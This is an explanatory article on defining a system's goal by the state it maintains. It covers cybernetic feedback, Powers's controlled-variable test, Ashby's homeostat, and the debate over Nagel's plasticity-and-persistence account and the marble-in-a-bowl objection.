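# Defining a physical system's goal by what it maintains

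## What it means to define a goal by behaviour

A goal is the state or outcome that a system's behaviour is directed at. People attribute goals to many things besides humans. A falcon hunts to catch prey, a thermostat keeps a room at 20 °C, a homing missile follows its target, and a mammal's body holds its own temperature steady. Since the first papers on cybernetics appeared in the 1940s, philosophers and engineers have tried to say what such systems have in common. Some of them define a system's goal only by its behaviour, as the state it keeps, returns to or converges on. This maintained-state definition does not refer to minds or designers.

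Critics have two main objections to defining a system's goal by what it maintains. The definition seems to give a goal to a marble in a bowl, which always rolls back to the bottom. And with enough freedom in choosing which state the system is said to maintain, someone can find a goal in any behaviour. Researchers in agent foundations, the theoretical study of what agents and goals are, have since taken up the proposal in their own terms.

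### Why leave minds out

Explaining something by its goal seems to explain it by something that comes later. Von Glasersfeld (1990), in *Teleology and the Concepts of Causation*, quotes Aristotle's example of a man who walks for the sake of his health. The health is meant to explain the walking, yet it comes afterwards, if at all. Scientists look for causes that precede their effects, and the philosopher Ernest Nagel called the belief that future events help bring themselves about "a species of superstition".

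The puzzle is easily solved for people, because a present state of mind, rather than the future outcome, causes the behaviour. The walker thinks of better health now and believes from past experience that walking produces it. Matthew Tugby's *Teleology* (2024) adds that explaining something by its purpose does not require the outcome to occur. A knife can have the function of cutting even if nobody ever cuts with it, and an event that never happens cannot cause anything.

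But a tadpole developing into a frog has no thought of a frog. Anyone who says that tadpoles and thermostats have goals must identify something in the present that plays the role the intention plays in the walker. For machines, the obvious candidate is the designer's intention. Tugby (2024), in *The property of goal-directedness*, explains why appealing to that intention cannot explain what goals are. An intention is already directed at something, so the appeal only explains one goal by another.

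Defining a system's goal by its designer's intention can also give the wrong answer. Arturo Rosenblueth and Norbert Wiener, two of the founders of cybernetics, pointed out in 1950 that a weapon might seek out victims its designer never meant it to hit. A system also may not need a designer to have a goal. If a working thermostat came together by accident, it would regulate a room as well as a designed one.

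Behaviour has neither of these drawbacks. Anyone can test it by putting the system in different situations and seeing whether its behaviour changes in a way that produces the same outcome, even if they know very little about what is inside.

It is easy to overrate the advantage of defining a goal by behaviour that can be observed. The biologist Ernst Mayr held that a process is goal-directed when an evolved program, chiefly a genetic one, guides it. Nagel objected that nobody can observe the program, so people must be judging by something else. Okasha (2022), in *Goal Attributions in Biology*, finds the objection weak because how people recognise a goal-directed process is a separate question from what makes it goal-directed. Behaviour might be very good evidence of a goal without being what the goal consists in, much as a rash is evidence of measles. Under the maintained-state definition,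 keeping, returning to or converging on a state is all there is to having it as a goal, which is a stronger claim than that such behaviour is evidence of the goal.

### Four things that "maintaining a state" can mean

In the study of dynamical systems, a system's state is everything about it that affects how it will change next. For a marble in a bowl, the state is its position and velocity, and for a heated room it is roughly the temperature and whether the heater is on. The state space is the set of all states the system could be in, and the system traces a path through it over time.

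An attractor is a set of states that the system approaches from all nearby states, and its basin of attraction is the set of starting states from which the system ends up there. Friction brings the marble to rest at the bottom of the bowl, so that resting state is an attractor. Its basin includes every combination of position and velocity that does not carry the marble over the rim. An attractor can also contain many states, such as those in the regular swing of a pendulum clock, which the clock settles back into after a nudge. A disturbance is a change, from outside or inside the system, that would move it away from a state if nothing compensated for the change. Examples are a flick of the marble and a window left open in January.

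In *Goal-directed systems and the good* (1992), Mark Bedau clearly states the maintained-state definition, although he argues against it. On this definition, a goal-directed system tends to maintain a state despite disturbances. When something threatens to deflect the system from that state, its behaviour changes so that it heads for the state again. The system need not hold the state exactly. It can hover near it, as the water content of a mammal's blood hovers near 90%, or get ever closer without reaching it.

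"Maintain" can mean several things, though, and they are not equally demanding.

The weakest sense of maintaining a state is *staying*, where the system remains in the state as long as nothing interferes. *Returning* is stronger because the system must get back to the state after a disturbance. A frictionless pendulum stays but does not return. Left alone, it repeats the same swing for ever, but if a push widens the swing, it keeps the wider one. *Converging* means reaching the state from far away, which requires a wide basin of attraction and not just recovery from small nudges. Finally, *compensating* means that a disturbance changes the system's own activity in a way that offsets the disturbance.

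The difference between returning and compensating is clearest when the disturbance persists. If someone tilts the bowl and leaves it tilted, the marble settles at a different spot in the bowl. If someone leaves the window open, the heater runs for longer and keeps the room near 20 °C, unless the room loses heat faster than the heater can supply it.

| System and candidate goal | Stays | Returns | Converges from afar | Compensates |
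|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rock on level ground: lying where it is | Yes | No, a kicked rock lies where it lands | No | No |
| Marble in a bowl: at rest at the bottom | Yes | Yes, unless it goes over the rim | From anywhere inside the bowl, not from outside | Doubtful: gravity pulls it back, but no part of the system changes what it does |
| Thermostat with heater and room: 20 °C | Nearly, the temperature hovers | Yes | Yes, within the heater's power | Yes |
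| Hunting falcon: prey caught | No, the hunt is over | No | Yes, from many places in a field | Yes, it changes course when the prey moves |

Staying in a state is clearly too weak a criterion, since it gives a goal to every stone that lies still. The two readings that best fit the word "maintain" are too strict, because they exclude Tugby's example of the falcon, whose hunt leads to an outcome that happens only once. Mayr held that goal-directed processes in general stop when they reach their endpoint, as a salmon's journey stops at the stream where it hatched. Yet he also counted the regulation of body temperature as goal-directed, and that continues for as long as the animal lives. A definition that covers both has to allow for states that a system holds and outcomes that it reaches once. Barandiaran and Rama, in *Sensorimotor teleology and goal directedness*, make room for goals like the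 falcon's by treating goals as "transient attractors".

Only the compensating reading separates the thermostat and the falcon from the rock and the marble, as most people would. Even this separation depends on the table's "doubtful" entry for the marble. Bedau describes the marble as adjusting automatically when something deflects it, and if that counts as compensation, the marble passes too.

### Goals, functions and intentions

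A goal in this sense is different from a biological function. Okasha observes that it makes sense to ask what a stag's antlers are for but not what their goal is, because antlers do not do anything that could have a goal. Tugby makes a similar point about coat pegs and fridge magnets, which have functions when people use them but are too simple to show goal-directed behaviour.

Even when a behaviour has both a goal and a function, the two can differ. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright gave the example of freshwater plankton that move up and down in the water over the course of a day. He wrote that experiments with artificial light can establish that the goal of this movement is to keep the light around the plankton roughly constant, but he took its function to be a steady supply of oxygen. Okasha corrects the biology and thinks the likelier benefit is avoiding predators, but on either account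 the plankton respond to the light and benefit from something that varies with it. Goal and function can differ in this way because, on the standard theory, a trait's function depends on which of its effects natural selection favoured in the past, while the state an animal maintains depends on how it behaves now.

Nagel thought that functions depend on goals. On his account, shivering has a function because it contributes to a goal of the body, a core temperature of about 37 °C. If he was right, biologists need a definition of goals before they can define functions, which is a large part of why philosophers of biology cared about the maintained-state definition.

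A goal in this sense need not involve conscious intention, but "goal-directed" also has a stricter established use. Researchers who study animal minds usually call behaviour goal-directed only if it comes from a mental representation of the goal. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed a test for this, in which a rat learns to press a lever for food and is then conditioned to find the food unattractive. If the rat keeps pressing, Dickinson classes the pressing as habit. An insect flying towards a light has no goal by the stricter standard, but it does have one by Mayr's and Nagel's. The maintained-state definition is similar to theirs.

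Okasha doubts that the wider sense of "goal" includes the narrower one, with intentions as a special case of maintained states. Some people pursue a goal briefly and then do something else, or give up at the first obstacle. They intended the outcome, but their behaviour shows little of the steadiness that the maintained-state definition requires.

### What a good definition has to do

Tugby asks for an account that is "counterexample-free, non-circular, and non-trivial". Together with the more specific demands in Okasha and Bedau, these requirements make five tests.

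- The definition should exclude what plainly has no goal. Bedau's examples include water flowing downhill and a pendulum coming to rest.
- It should allow goals that a system never reaches. A missile that follows a decoy still had the target as its goal, and a salmon may head for a stream that has dried up.
- It should pick out one goal where there is only one. Tugby describes his baby son crying at night while his parents sleep through it. The crying might have been for milk, for play or for a cuddle, and since nobody came, nothing that happened settles which.
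- It should not use the word "goal", or a word that depends on it. "The state a thermostat keeps when it is working properly" fails, because working properly means working in a way that serves the thermostat's goal.
- Not everything should satisfy it.

One of these tests, that the definition must avoid goal-words, applies only to those who hope to explain goals in terms of something else. Bedau, who thinks that goals involve benefit to someone or something, argues that using two concepts to help explain each other can still be informative.

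The demand that a definition exclude things that plainly have no goal rests on judgements about particular cases, and these judgements have changed. Before Newton, people commonly regarded the fall of heavy bodies and the rise of smoke as goal-directed, because they thought each thing had a natural place. Nagel mentions this in a passage that Suppes quotes in *Reflections on Ernest Nagel's 1977 Dewey Lectures*, and concludes that it is at least an open question whether today's dividing line has an objective basis. Okasha goes further, suggesting that the things we call goal-directed, from the growth of an embryo to the writing of an article, may share only a tendency to strike observers in a certain way. Psychologists have found that people see intention where there is none from an early age. If Okasha's suggestion is right, a definition that counts the marble as goal-directed departs from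 common opinion, but it is less clear that it gets a fact wrong.

Okasha concludes that no definition of this kind has managed to exclude the marble, single out one goal and allow for unreached goals all at once. Lee and McShea, in *Operationalizing Goal Directedness*, also find no consensus among philosophers, and they postpone the question. They measure how well systems recover from disturbances and how many routes lead them to the same outcome. They apply these measures to systems that most people already agree are goal-directed, so they can rank bacteria or missiles without settling whether a marble is goal-directed.

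Critics often confuse two ways in which a definition can let in too much. One is to be too liberal, which means setting a real test that the wrong systems pass. Nagel made this objection to Mayr's definition, arguing that it would count the knee reflex as goal-directed because a program underlies it. The returning reading is too liberal in the same way if marbles have no goals. It still has content, because a kicked rock fails its test, and someone who knows that a marble passes can predict where the marble will be a minute after a flick. The natural way to fix a definition that is too liberal is to add a condition.

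A definition is trivial if nothing could fail to meet it. Tugby gives the example of philosophers who try to allow for unreached goals by saying that the outcome would have occurred if there had been no obstacle. If an obstacle is anything that prevents the outcome, this means only that the outcome would occur unless something stopped it. That is true of every system and every outcome, so no experiment could count against it.

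Bedau quotes Nagel's remark that if nearly all processes counted as goal-directed, the concept "would not be differentiating" and would therefore be superfluous. This is a serious objection to the concept's usefulness, but a test that nearly everything passes still excludes some things, and it can still tell us something about each thing that passes.

Whether a definition is trivial can also depend on when someone chooses the state. Suppose a person says, before anyone kicks the rock, that its goal is to lie beside the gate. The kick shows that this is false if maintaining a state means more than staying in it. If they instead wait until the rock stops and call that spot its goal, no kick could prove them wrong.

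## Negative feedback and the value a system holds steady

It is harder to assign a goal to a thermostat after the fact than to a kicked rock, because somebody set the dial beforehand and the setting affects what the heater does. A thermostat works by negative feedback, a kind of control in which the gap between a sensed value and a reference value (also called the set point) drives action that shrinks the gap. If a system's goal is the value that such a loop holds steady, then an engineer can measure that goal.

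### The 1943 paper

The best-known early version of this idea appears in *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology* (1943), by the physiologist Rosenblueth, the mathematician Wiener and the engineer Bigelow. According to Pickering's *The Birth of Cybernetics*, the paper grew out of Wiener and Bigelow's wartime attempt to build a device that would predict where an enemy aircraft would be when a shell reached it.

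They proposed to study any object, living or not, only by its input (the outside events that modify it) and its output (the changes it produces in its surroundings). They defined behaviour as any change of an object in relation to its surroundings. Since that covers nearly everything, they divided behaviour into parts, then kept one part and divided that again, making four divisions in all.

| Part they kept | What qualifies | Example | Example of what they left out |
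|---|---|---|---|
| Active | The object supplies the energy for its output | A torpedo under power | A thrown object |
| Purposeful | The behaviour may be interpreted as directed at a goal | A torpedo that seeks its target | A roulette wheel |
| Feedback, or "teleological" | Signals from the goal modify the behaviour on the way | A machine steering towards a moving light | A snake striking at a frog |
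| Predictive | The object heads for where the goal will be | A cat chasing a mouse | An amoeba following a source |

"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" calls goal-directed behavior "purposeful" and defines a goal as a final condition in which the object reaches "a definite correlation in time or in space" with another object or event. A target-seeking torpedo fits this definition because its run is meant to end with torpedo and ship in the same place. A clock does not, although people make clocks for a reason, because its movement has no particular final condition. The paper also excludes guns, since someone can deliberately fire a gun at random.

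"Behavior, Purpose and Teleology" concedes that the words "may be interpreted" make its definition of purposeful behavior vague. It keeps the definition on the grounds that the goal of a voluntary action is a physiological fact, not an interpretation. Someone who decides to drink chooses to bring the glass to their mouth, but does not choose which muscles to contract or in what order.

They defined teleological behaviour more exactly, as behaviour controlled by negative feedback. The margin of error between the object's present state and the goal guides its behaviour. Because this margin exists in the present, a teleological system needs no cause that comes after its effect and can be as deterministic as any other. They thought scientists had been right to reject such causes but wrong to stop studying goals as well.

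Rosenblueth and colleagues also suggested that all goal-directed behaviour requires negative feedback, because signals from the goal must direct the behaviour at some time. This is hard to reconcile with their example of a snake striking at a frog, since the strike is probably too fast for new information about the frog to reach the snake's muscles. The example fits the claim only if looking at the frog before the strike counts as feedback, but then "feedback" covers any aimed action.

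Even under the narrower definition, an observer has to decide which final state is the purpose, because the error is the difference between the object's present state and the final state "interpreted as the purpose". The phrase "signals from the goal" also suits a torpedo better than a thermostat. A temperature of 20 °C is not an object in the room that can send signals. The thermostat receives only the present temperature and compares it with a value inside the device.

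### Taylor's objections and the reply

In *Comments on a Mechanistic Conception of Purposefulness* (1950), the philosopher Richard Taylor attacked the paper's definitions. If behaviour is any change relative to the surroundings, he argued, then a still object behaves whenever the things around it move, as a parked car would when traffic passed. He also noted that the paper never defines "correlation", so he took the word in its ordinary sense of some mutual relation between two things. On that reading, a stone that rolls down a hill and stops against a fence has reached a final condition correlated with the fence. Taylor also doubted that anyone could identify the goal of an inanimate object without tacitly bringing in human goals.

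Rosenblueth and Wiener replied in the same issue of the journal with *Purposeful and Non-purposeful Behavior*. They remarked that Taylor seemed to object to almost everything in the original paper, and complained that he had not said what he thought a goal was. *The Engineering of Purpose*, a history of feedback control, opens by quoting their best example, a car that follows a man along a road in order to run him down. Rosenblueth and Wiener asked what important difference it would make to the analysis of the car's behaviour if mechanical sense organs and controls guided it instead of a human driver.

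The example shows that an observer can study both cars in the same way, by watching how each one steers when the man dodges, but it doesn't show that both have a goal. Taylor later explained goals by an agent's desires and beliefs. Someone who holds that view can accept that the cars move alike and still deny that the driverless one has a goal.

Taylor's point about correlation is a much stronger objection to the broad definition than to the narrow one. The margin of error between the stone and the fence does not steer the stone, so its behaviour is not teleological in the 1943 sense, whatever "correlation" means.

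### Once round the loop

The tank of a flush toilet is a simple feedback controller, and *The Engineering of Purpose* recommends lifting the lid to watch it. After a flush, the water level drops and a float on the surface drops with it, opening a valve that lets water in. The float rises with the water until it closes the valve. The float's position on its link to the valve sets the level at which the valve closes, so moving the float changes that level.

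The causes form a loop. The open valve lets water in, the water raises the float, and the rising float closes the valve. The feedback is negative because the inflow reduces the shortage of water that opened the valve. In positive feedback, the response increases the change that triggered it, as when a microphone picks up sound from its own loudspeaker and the sound grows into a howl.

### A heated room

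A room with a heater shows what value a loop like this really holds. Call the room's temperature T, the temperature outside T_out and the reference value T_ref. The room loses heat at a rate of k(T − T_out), where k is small if the room has good insulation. Suppose that the heater can vary its output, and that it supplies heat at a rate of K(T_ref − T), where K measures how strongly it reacts to a gap. The room stops warming or cooling when the two rates are equal:

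K(T_ref − T) = k(T − T_out), and therefore T = (k·T_out + K·T_ref) / (k + K).

If k is 1, K is 9, the outside temperature is 0 °C and the reference value is 20 °C, the room settles at 180/10, or 18 °C. If the outside temperature falls to −10 °C, the room settles at 17 °C.

The room stays two degrees short because the heater's output depends on the gap, not because the thermometer is bad or the heater is weak. At 18 °C the room loses 18 units of heat, and the two-degree gap makes the heater supply 18 units. If the room reached 20 °C, the heater would stop and the room would cool. Raising K to 99 narrows the gap without closing it, and the room settles at 19.8 °C, or at 19.7 °C in the colder weather.

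The control still works well. Without the heater, the room would end up at the outside temperature, so a ten-degree fall outside would cause a ten-degree fall inside. With K at 9, the same fall outside lowers the room temperature by one degree.

The system therefore holds the room at a different value from the one it compares the room with, and either could be called its goal. If the maintained-state definition is read literally, the goal is the held value, 18 °C. But then the cold weather gives the thermostat a new goal of 17 °C, although nobody has touched the dial and the controller works exactly as before. The literal reading also makes the thermostat more like the marble in the tilted bowl, because a lasting disturbance shifts where each one settles, although the heater keeps the room's shift small.

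Most people would name the reference value instead, and Principia Cybernetica Web's *Goal-directedness* treats a thermostat's setting as its goal. The setting stays the same whatever the weather, and it helps explain how much heat the heater produces at each temperature. But the room never reaches 20 °C unless it is at least that warm outside, so this goal is not a state the system keeps, returns to or converges on.

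The reference value also depends on the device's internal mechanism. Suppose a second heater has a reference value of 18 °C and gives out a constant 18 units of heat plus a correction of 9(18 − T). Its total output is 18 + 9(18 − T), which equals 9(20 − T), so the two heaters behave identically at every temperature. Yet one compares the room with 20 °C and the other with 18 °C. Anyone who says that the goal is the reference value therefore cannot define the goal by behaviour alone.

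### What integral control changes

Engineers can remove the shortfall with integral control, in which the gap sets how fast the heating changes rather than how much heating there is. The heater keeps turning up while the room is below 20 °C and keeps turning down while it is above, so the heating stops changing only when the gap is zero. The heater settles at 20 units of heat when the outside is at 0 °C and at 30 units when it is at −10 °C. The room ends up at 20 °C both times, provided the heater has enough power and the loop does not keep overshooting.

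For steady disturbances, then, the held value and the reference value are the same. Adding a constant 18 units of heat makes no lasting difference either, because the controller turns the rest of its heating down by the same amount. But a disturbance that keeps growing leaves a gap between the two. If the outside temperature drops by one degree an hour, the heating must rise by one unit an hour. A controller that adds two units an hour for each degree of gap will therefore leave the room half a degree too cold until the outside temperature stops falling.

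Integral control also does not guarantee the temperature of the room itself. If the thermometer reads one degree too high, the controller holds the reading at 20 °C and the room at 19 °C. Raising the reference value to 21 °C would bring the room to 20 °C, and an outside observer could not distinguish this controller from one with an accurate thermometer and a reference value of 20 °C.

### Powers's test for the controlled variable

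William T. Powers, who applied control theory to psychology, based his account on the sensed value. "Control systems control what they sense," he wrote in *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (1978). He thought that psychologists had missed this because they misread a diagram in one of Wiener's books. They took an arrow labelled "input", which enters the diagram from the left, for a stimulus, but it is the reference signal, which the user of a machine sets from outside. Powers argued that in an organism, processes inside the body set the reference signal, and that "purpose" is another name for this signal.

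Powers therefore identified the goal with the reference value, but he could only infer it from the value at which an organism keeps its input. How closely the two values match depends on the loop gain, which is the strength of the system's reaction multiplied by the effect of that reaction on the input. The loop gain is negative in negative feedback. In the heated room it is −9, and a tenth of each disturbance gets through. Powers estimated gains of −30 or stronger for most practised people in his experiments, which lets through about 3% of a disturbance or less. At such gains the held value is a good guide to the reference value.

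The actions of a good controller are a poor guide to what it controls. The heater's output is 0.9(20 − T_out), or 0.99(20 − T_out) if K is 99. Someone who plots the heater's fuel use against the weather will learn how well the room keeps its heat but very little about the controller. Powers gave the example of a bird that turns its head to follow a bug. The turn matches the bug's movement very precisely, but the match comes from the geometry of vision and would look the same for many different nervous systems.

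Powers looked for the variable that a system's actions hold steady, rather than studying the actions alone. The experimenter guesses which variable the system controls and disturbs that variable. They work out how much it should change if the system is not controlling it, and compare this with the actual change. If the change is far smaller than expected, they check that the system senses the variable, for example by blocking the system's view of it, and that the system's own actions cancel the disturbance. These checks exclude things that come back to rest without sensing anything.

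Two people can try this with two rubber bands knotted together. In Living Control Systems' *Do it yourself*, each person hooks a finger through one end, and they stretch the bands about an inch above a mark on the table. The Controller tries to keep the knot over the mark while the Experimenter moves a finger to disturb it. If the bands are alike and the Controller holds still, the knot moves half as far as the Experimenter's finger. When the Controller works to keep the knot in place, it barely moves, because the Controller's finger moves as far as the Experimenter's in the opposite direction.

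Powers ran a more exact version on a computer screen. A person moved a handle to control a cursor, while the computer added a smoothly varying random disturbance that the person could detect only through the cursor. Practised subjects who were asked to keep the cursor level with a row of dots held it to within about 2% of its full range. They did equally well when asked to hold it somewhere else, so the apparatus had not fixed the reference value. Subjects could also keep the cursor moving in a slow rhythm. In that case the controlled variable was the pattern of movement, and no single position was the goal.

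### Variables that move together

With matching rubber bands, an observer can't tell from the finger movements whether the Controller's goal is to keep the knot still or to mirror the Experimenter's finger. The Experimenter can test this by using a band twice as stiff as the Controller's. The Controller then has to move twice as far as the Experimenter to keep the knot still, so a Controller who only mirrored the Experimenter's finger would let the knot drift.

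Other guesses are still possible after that change. The Controller might be keeping the knot directly above the mark, or keeping it in front of the mark as seen from the Controller's chair. These differ because the knot is an inch above the table, but the experimenter can observe the difference only if the Controller's head moves. An experimenter can tell two variables apart only if they have thought of both and can disturb one without disturbing the other.

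Powers built this difficulty into an experiment with four cursors side by side. Each had its own random disturbance, and the handle moved the first and third in one direction and the second and fourth in the other. A subject could hold one cursor still, keep two of them level, or keep three in a straight line. Powers counted sixteen such variables, but a subject could control only one at a time because the handle moved only up and down.

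Suppose the subject is holding the first cursor still, but the experimenter guesses that the subject is controlling the gap between the first and fourth cursors. If the disturbances are equally large and independent of one another, the variance of the gap is a third of what it would be if the handle moved independently of the disturbances. The wrong guess therefore looks partly right. The first cursor hardly varies at all, so it is the better candidate, but the experimenter learns this only by testing it.

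Powers found further evidence by covering cursors with cardboard. Control failed when he covered the cursor that the subject was controlling, but not when he covered the others. If the subject had been controlling the gap, covering the fourth cursor would also have made control fail.

An experimenter who looks only for correlations is likely to misidentify the variable the subject is controlling. Powers found that the handle's correlation with the controlled variable was usually below 0.1, while its correlation with uncontrolled variables could be as high as 0.8. Its correlation with the disturbance, which the subject could not see, was usually above 0.99. A good controller keeps the controlled variable so steady that the variable seems unrelated to the behaviour.

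Powers's test partly answers Taylor's worry about smuggling in human goals. The experimenter still has to supply the guesses, but an experiment can show that a guess is wrong. It cannot show that the last remaining guess is the only one possible.

### Limits instead of a set point

Powers's method assumes that the loop stays the same during the test. In the 1940s, the British psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby built a machine that could change its own feedback loops. His homeostat had four units, each with a pivoted magnet whose position set the current that the unit sent to the others and back to itself. A stepping switch in each unit determined how strongly the incoming currents acted and in which direction. The switch moved only when the unit's magnet swung outside its limits. It then stepped to another setting, which Ashby had chosen at random, and the stepping continued until the machine reached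 a combination that kept all the magnets within their limits. If someone reversed one of the connections, the machine could often find a new combination that worked.

Ashby called the variables that must stay within limits "essential variables." In an animal, these are the variables its survival depends on, such as body temperature. A person's body temperature must stay between roughly 35 and 40 °C, according to Principia Cybernetica Web.

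The heated room could work in the same way. Suppose that whenever its temperature leaves the range from 14 to 24 °C, a switch picks a new value of K at random from −9, −3, 3 and 9, and gives it time to take effect. A negative K reverses the heater's response, so a room at 18 °C gets colder until it leaves the range and the switch picks again. With K at 3 and the outside at 0 °C, the room settles at 15 °C and the switching stops. If the outside then falls to −10 °C, the room cools towards 12.5 °C, and the switching starts again when it drops below 14 °C. Now only a K of 9 can keep the room in the range, and the room settles at 17 °C.

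This room has three candidates for its goal: the reference value of 20 °C, the temperature at which it settles, and the range from 14 to 24 °C. The temperature at which it settles depends on the weather and on which setting the switch reached first. Principia Cybernetica Web allows a goal to be a set of acceptable states, and the range is a good candidate because the room changes its own wiring only when the temperature leaves that range. An experimenter who disturbed the room gently, as Powers's test requires, would find it holding 15 °C and have no reason to suspect that the range existed.

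## Plasticity and persistence, and why they admit a marble in a bowl

Powers called something a controller only after checking that it sensed the variable it held steady. Other theorists dropped this and every other requirement about the mechanism. They said a system has a goal if its behaviour shows plasticity and persistence. Plasticity means reaching the same outcome from different starting points or by different routes, and persistence means compensating for disturbances so that the outcome still comes about.

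This solves the problem of the two heaters that behave identically but have different reference values, because they now have the same goal. But many things reach the same outcome from different starting points, and most of them are neither animals nor machines.

### Three versions of the account

Gerd Sommerhoff gave the account a mathematical form in *Analytical Biology* (1950) and called the pattern "directive correlation". Stern (2020), in *A Sharper Image*, quotes the condition as Sommerhoff later stated it. The condition relates one variable from the surroundings, e, to one from the system's action, a. If the action is directed at a goal, the two must satisfy an equation f(a, e) = 0 at some moment for the goal to come about afterwards.

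For a hunting falcon, e could be the bearing that would intercept its prey, and a could be the bearing it flies. The equation is then a − e = 0. When the prey swerves, e changes, and the falcon catches it only if a changes by the same amount.

A stone that happens to hit a bird is also on the right bearing, so satisfying the equation is not enough to make a process goal-directed. Sommerhoff added that a and e must be independent, or "orthogonal". The falcon could fly in any direction wherever the prey was, so something in the falcon has to make its bearing match the prey's. He also thought that goal-directed processes produce results that would otherwise be very improbable. If the falcon has to fly within one degree of the right bearing, a bearing picked at random would be good enough about once in 180 attempts.

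Improbability cannot be what distinguishes goals, because, as Stern points out, the laws of physics have the same form. When light passes from water into air, its angles on the two sides of the surface satisfy an exact equation that two random angles would almost never satisfy. Only the independence condition can exclude this case, because the law of refraction fixes the second angle once the first is given.

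The philosopher R. B. Braithwaite emphasized the range of circumstances in which the goal still comes about. According to Tugby, this range includes different surroundings as well as different starting positions in the same surroundings. A falcon that catches pigeons from any corner of a field is plastic with respect to starting position, and one that also catches them in wind, in rain and among buildings is plastic in Braithwaite's sense too. Kodaj's *The Metaphysics of Spooky Teleology* bases a definition on Braithwaite's plasticity, but the definition is meant for a kind of goal-directedness that most physicalists would say does not exist.

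Ernest Nagel combined plasticity with persistence, and his main example was the water in a mammal's blood. The kidneys take water out of the blood and the muscles release water into it. If drinking, sweating or anything else moves the water content away from about 90%, both rates change in the direction that brings it back.

Suppose an animal's blood gains 5 units of water an hour from drinking and 2 from the muscles, and loses 1 in sweat and 6 through the kidneys. Gains and losses are both 7, so the water content stays the same. If sweating rises to 4 units and nothing else changes, the blood loses 3 more units than it gains each hour. The kidneys could make up the difference by removing only 3 units. They could also remove 4 while the muscles release 3. The behaviour is persistent because the body offsets the extra sweating, and plastic because it can do so in more than one way.

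Nagel's general definition, which Tugby sets out, follows the same steps. It assigns a variable to each part of the system that affects whether the system is in the goal state. A "primary variation" is a change in one variable that would take the system out of the goal state if the other variables stayed the same. The system is directed at that state if, after a primary variation, its other parts change so that it returns to the state or moves toward it. The definition leaves open how the parts do this. The wider the range of primary variations a system can make up for, the more goal-directed it is.

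### The equilibrium problem

A marble in a bowl passes both tests. It reaches the bottom from any side, so its behaviour is plastic, and it rolls back after a flick, so its behaviour is persistent. A pendulum repeatedly disturbed by gusts of wind passes for the same reasons. Bedau calls the task of excluding these systems the "equilibrium problem". Philosophers such as Israel Scheffler had made many other criticisms of the account, but Bedau thought this was the one that kept recurring. Nagel himself conceded that plasticity and persistence occur in "well nigh all processes in which some equilibrium state is restored".

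A bowl can hold a marble as steadily as a heater holds a room's temperature. A lasting disturbance shifts where the marble settles, but the size of the shift depends on the bowl. In a bowl that curves ten times as sharply, the same steady push moves the marble only a tenth as far. Keeping the shift small therefore doesn't distinguish the heater from the marble. A test that only integral control could pass would exclude both the marble and an ordinary heater.

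Nagel worries that accepting that marbles have goals would make the concept of a goal superfluous. Bedau objects that faulty systems would also have the wrong goals. If a thermostat's sensor slips and the room stays at a steady 30 °C, the behaviour is plastic and persistent with respect to 30 °C. That temperature would then be the thermostat's goal, and nobody could say the thermostat was failing to reach it.

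Another response is that a plastic and persistent system has a goal only if people take an interest in the state it maintains. Bedau raises three objections. This response implies that there were no goal-directed systems before there were humans. Nobody cares about most of the goals that living things have, and some species will probably die out before anyone discovers them. And caring whether a marble returns to the bottom of a bowl does not give the marble a goal.

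### Six conditions that might exclude the marble

Most defenders of the account suspected that marbles and pendulums are too simple to have goals, so they looked for an extra condition that these systems fail. Nagel, following Sommerhoff, proposed that the variables governing a goal-directed system must be independent, so that within limits any value of one can occur with any value of the others. He did not make clear which variables he meant. Bedau tests six conditions, S1 to S6, most of them interpretations or repairs of Nagel's proposal.

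On the most straightforward reading, S1, at least two independent variables must govern the system. An ideal pendulum fails this test. When its bob is at an angle θ from the vertical, its angular acceleration back toward the vertical is (g/L) sin θ, where g is the strength of gravity and L is the length of the string. Since g and L never change, the acceleration depends only on the angle.

In Bedau's counterexamples, g and L vary. L becomes a second variable if the bob hangs from a rubber band that stretches and shrinks with the local temperature, and g becomes one if the pendulum hangs beneath a drifting balloon, though climbing ten kilometres weakens gravity by only about 0.3%. Neither change gives the pendulum a goal. Most real pendulums satisfy S1 anyway, because their length and the air resistance vary slightly, so the condition excludes only idealised ones.

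The temperature and the altitude affect how the bob returns, but gravity alone brings it back. S2 therefore requires at least two independent restoring forces. The rubber and balloon pendulums fail, while the blood-water system passes because it has both kidneys and muscles. But a pendulum with a steel bob and a magnet underneath also passes, since gravity and magnetism both pull the bob towards the lowest point. Adding a magnet does not give a pendulum a goal any more than adding a rubber band does. S2 is also too strict, although Bedau does not make this point. It excludes the tank of a flush toilet, a standard example of feedback control, because the tank can restore its water level only by the flow through its valve.

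Gravity and the magnet only happen to pull the same way, so S3 adds that the restoring forces must be coordinated. This excludes the magnetic pendulum, but it also excludes the kidneys and muscles, because each responds only to the amount of water in the blood and not to the other. Counting responses to the same quantity as coordination would readmit the magnetic pendulum, since gravity's pull on the bob and the magnet's pull both depend on where the bob is. Bedau adds that some complex equilibrium systems without goals satisfy S3 as it stands.

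S4 instead requires that what deflects the system be independent of what restores it. All the pendulums fail this requirement, because where the bob has been pushed determines how hard it is pulled back. Nearly everything that has a goal also fails, since persistence consists in matching corrections to disturbances. A heater, for example, controls a room's temperature only if its output depends on the weather.

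### The Watt governor and the broken bowl

Nagel answered this difficulty by distinguishing a match that the system itself produces from one that the laws of nature guarantee. His example was the Watt governor, which keeps a steam engine at a steady speed. Two weighted arms spin with the engine and spread further apart as it speeds up, and the spreading arms reduce the supply of steam. If someone disconnects the governor, the engine can run at any speed whatever the spread of the arms, because no law of nature links the two. Nagel said that if a law did link them, the engine and governor would no longer count as goal-directed.

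The resulting condition, S5, requires the deflecting and restoring variables to be independent, apart from any balance that the system itself brings about. Tugby thinks the marble fails this condition because the laws of motion fix both the force that displaces it and the force that returns it. Bedau argues that the marble passes. If someone shatters the bowl or slices off its sides, the marble no longer rolls back, so the bowl's shape plays the same role as the connection between the governor and the engine.

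Bedau seems to be right that S5 admits the marble. A defender of Nagel could object that a disconnected governor still has arms that can spread by any amount, while a marble on a flat table has no restoring force that could vary independently of its position. But the force at a given position depends on the bowl's shape, so it takes a particular bowl to link the two. In a bowl with a radius of 20 cm, gravity pulls a marble 2 cm from the bottom back with about a tenth of the marble's weight, and in a bowl with a radius of 40 cm the pull is half that.

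The wording of S5 is also a problem. In Bedau's version, the system brings about the balance between the variables "because of their role in goal-directed processes". If that phrase adds a requirement, someone has to know which processes are goal-directed before applying the test.

### How indirect does the connection have to be?

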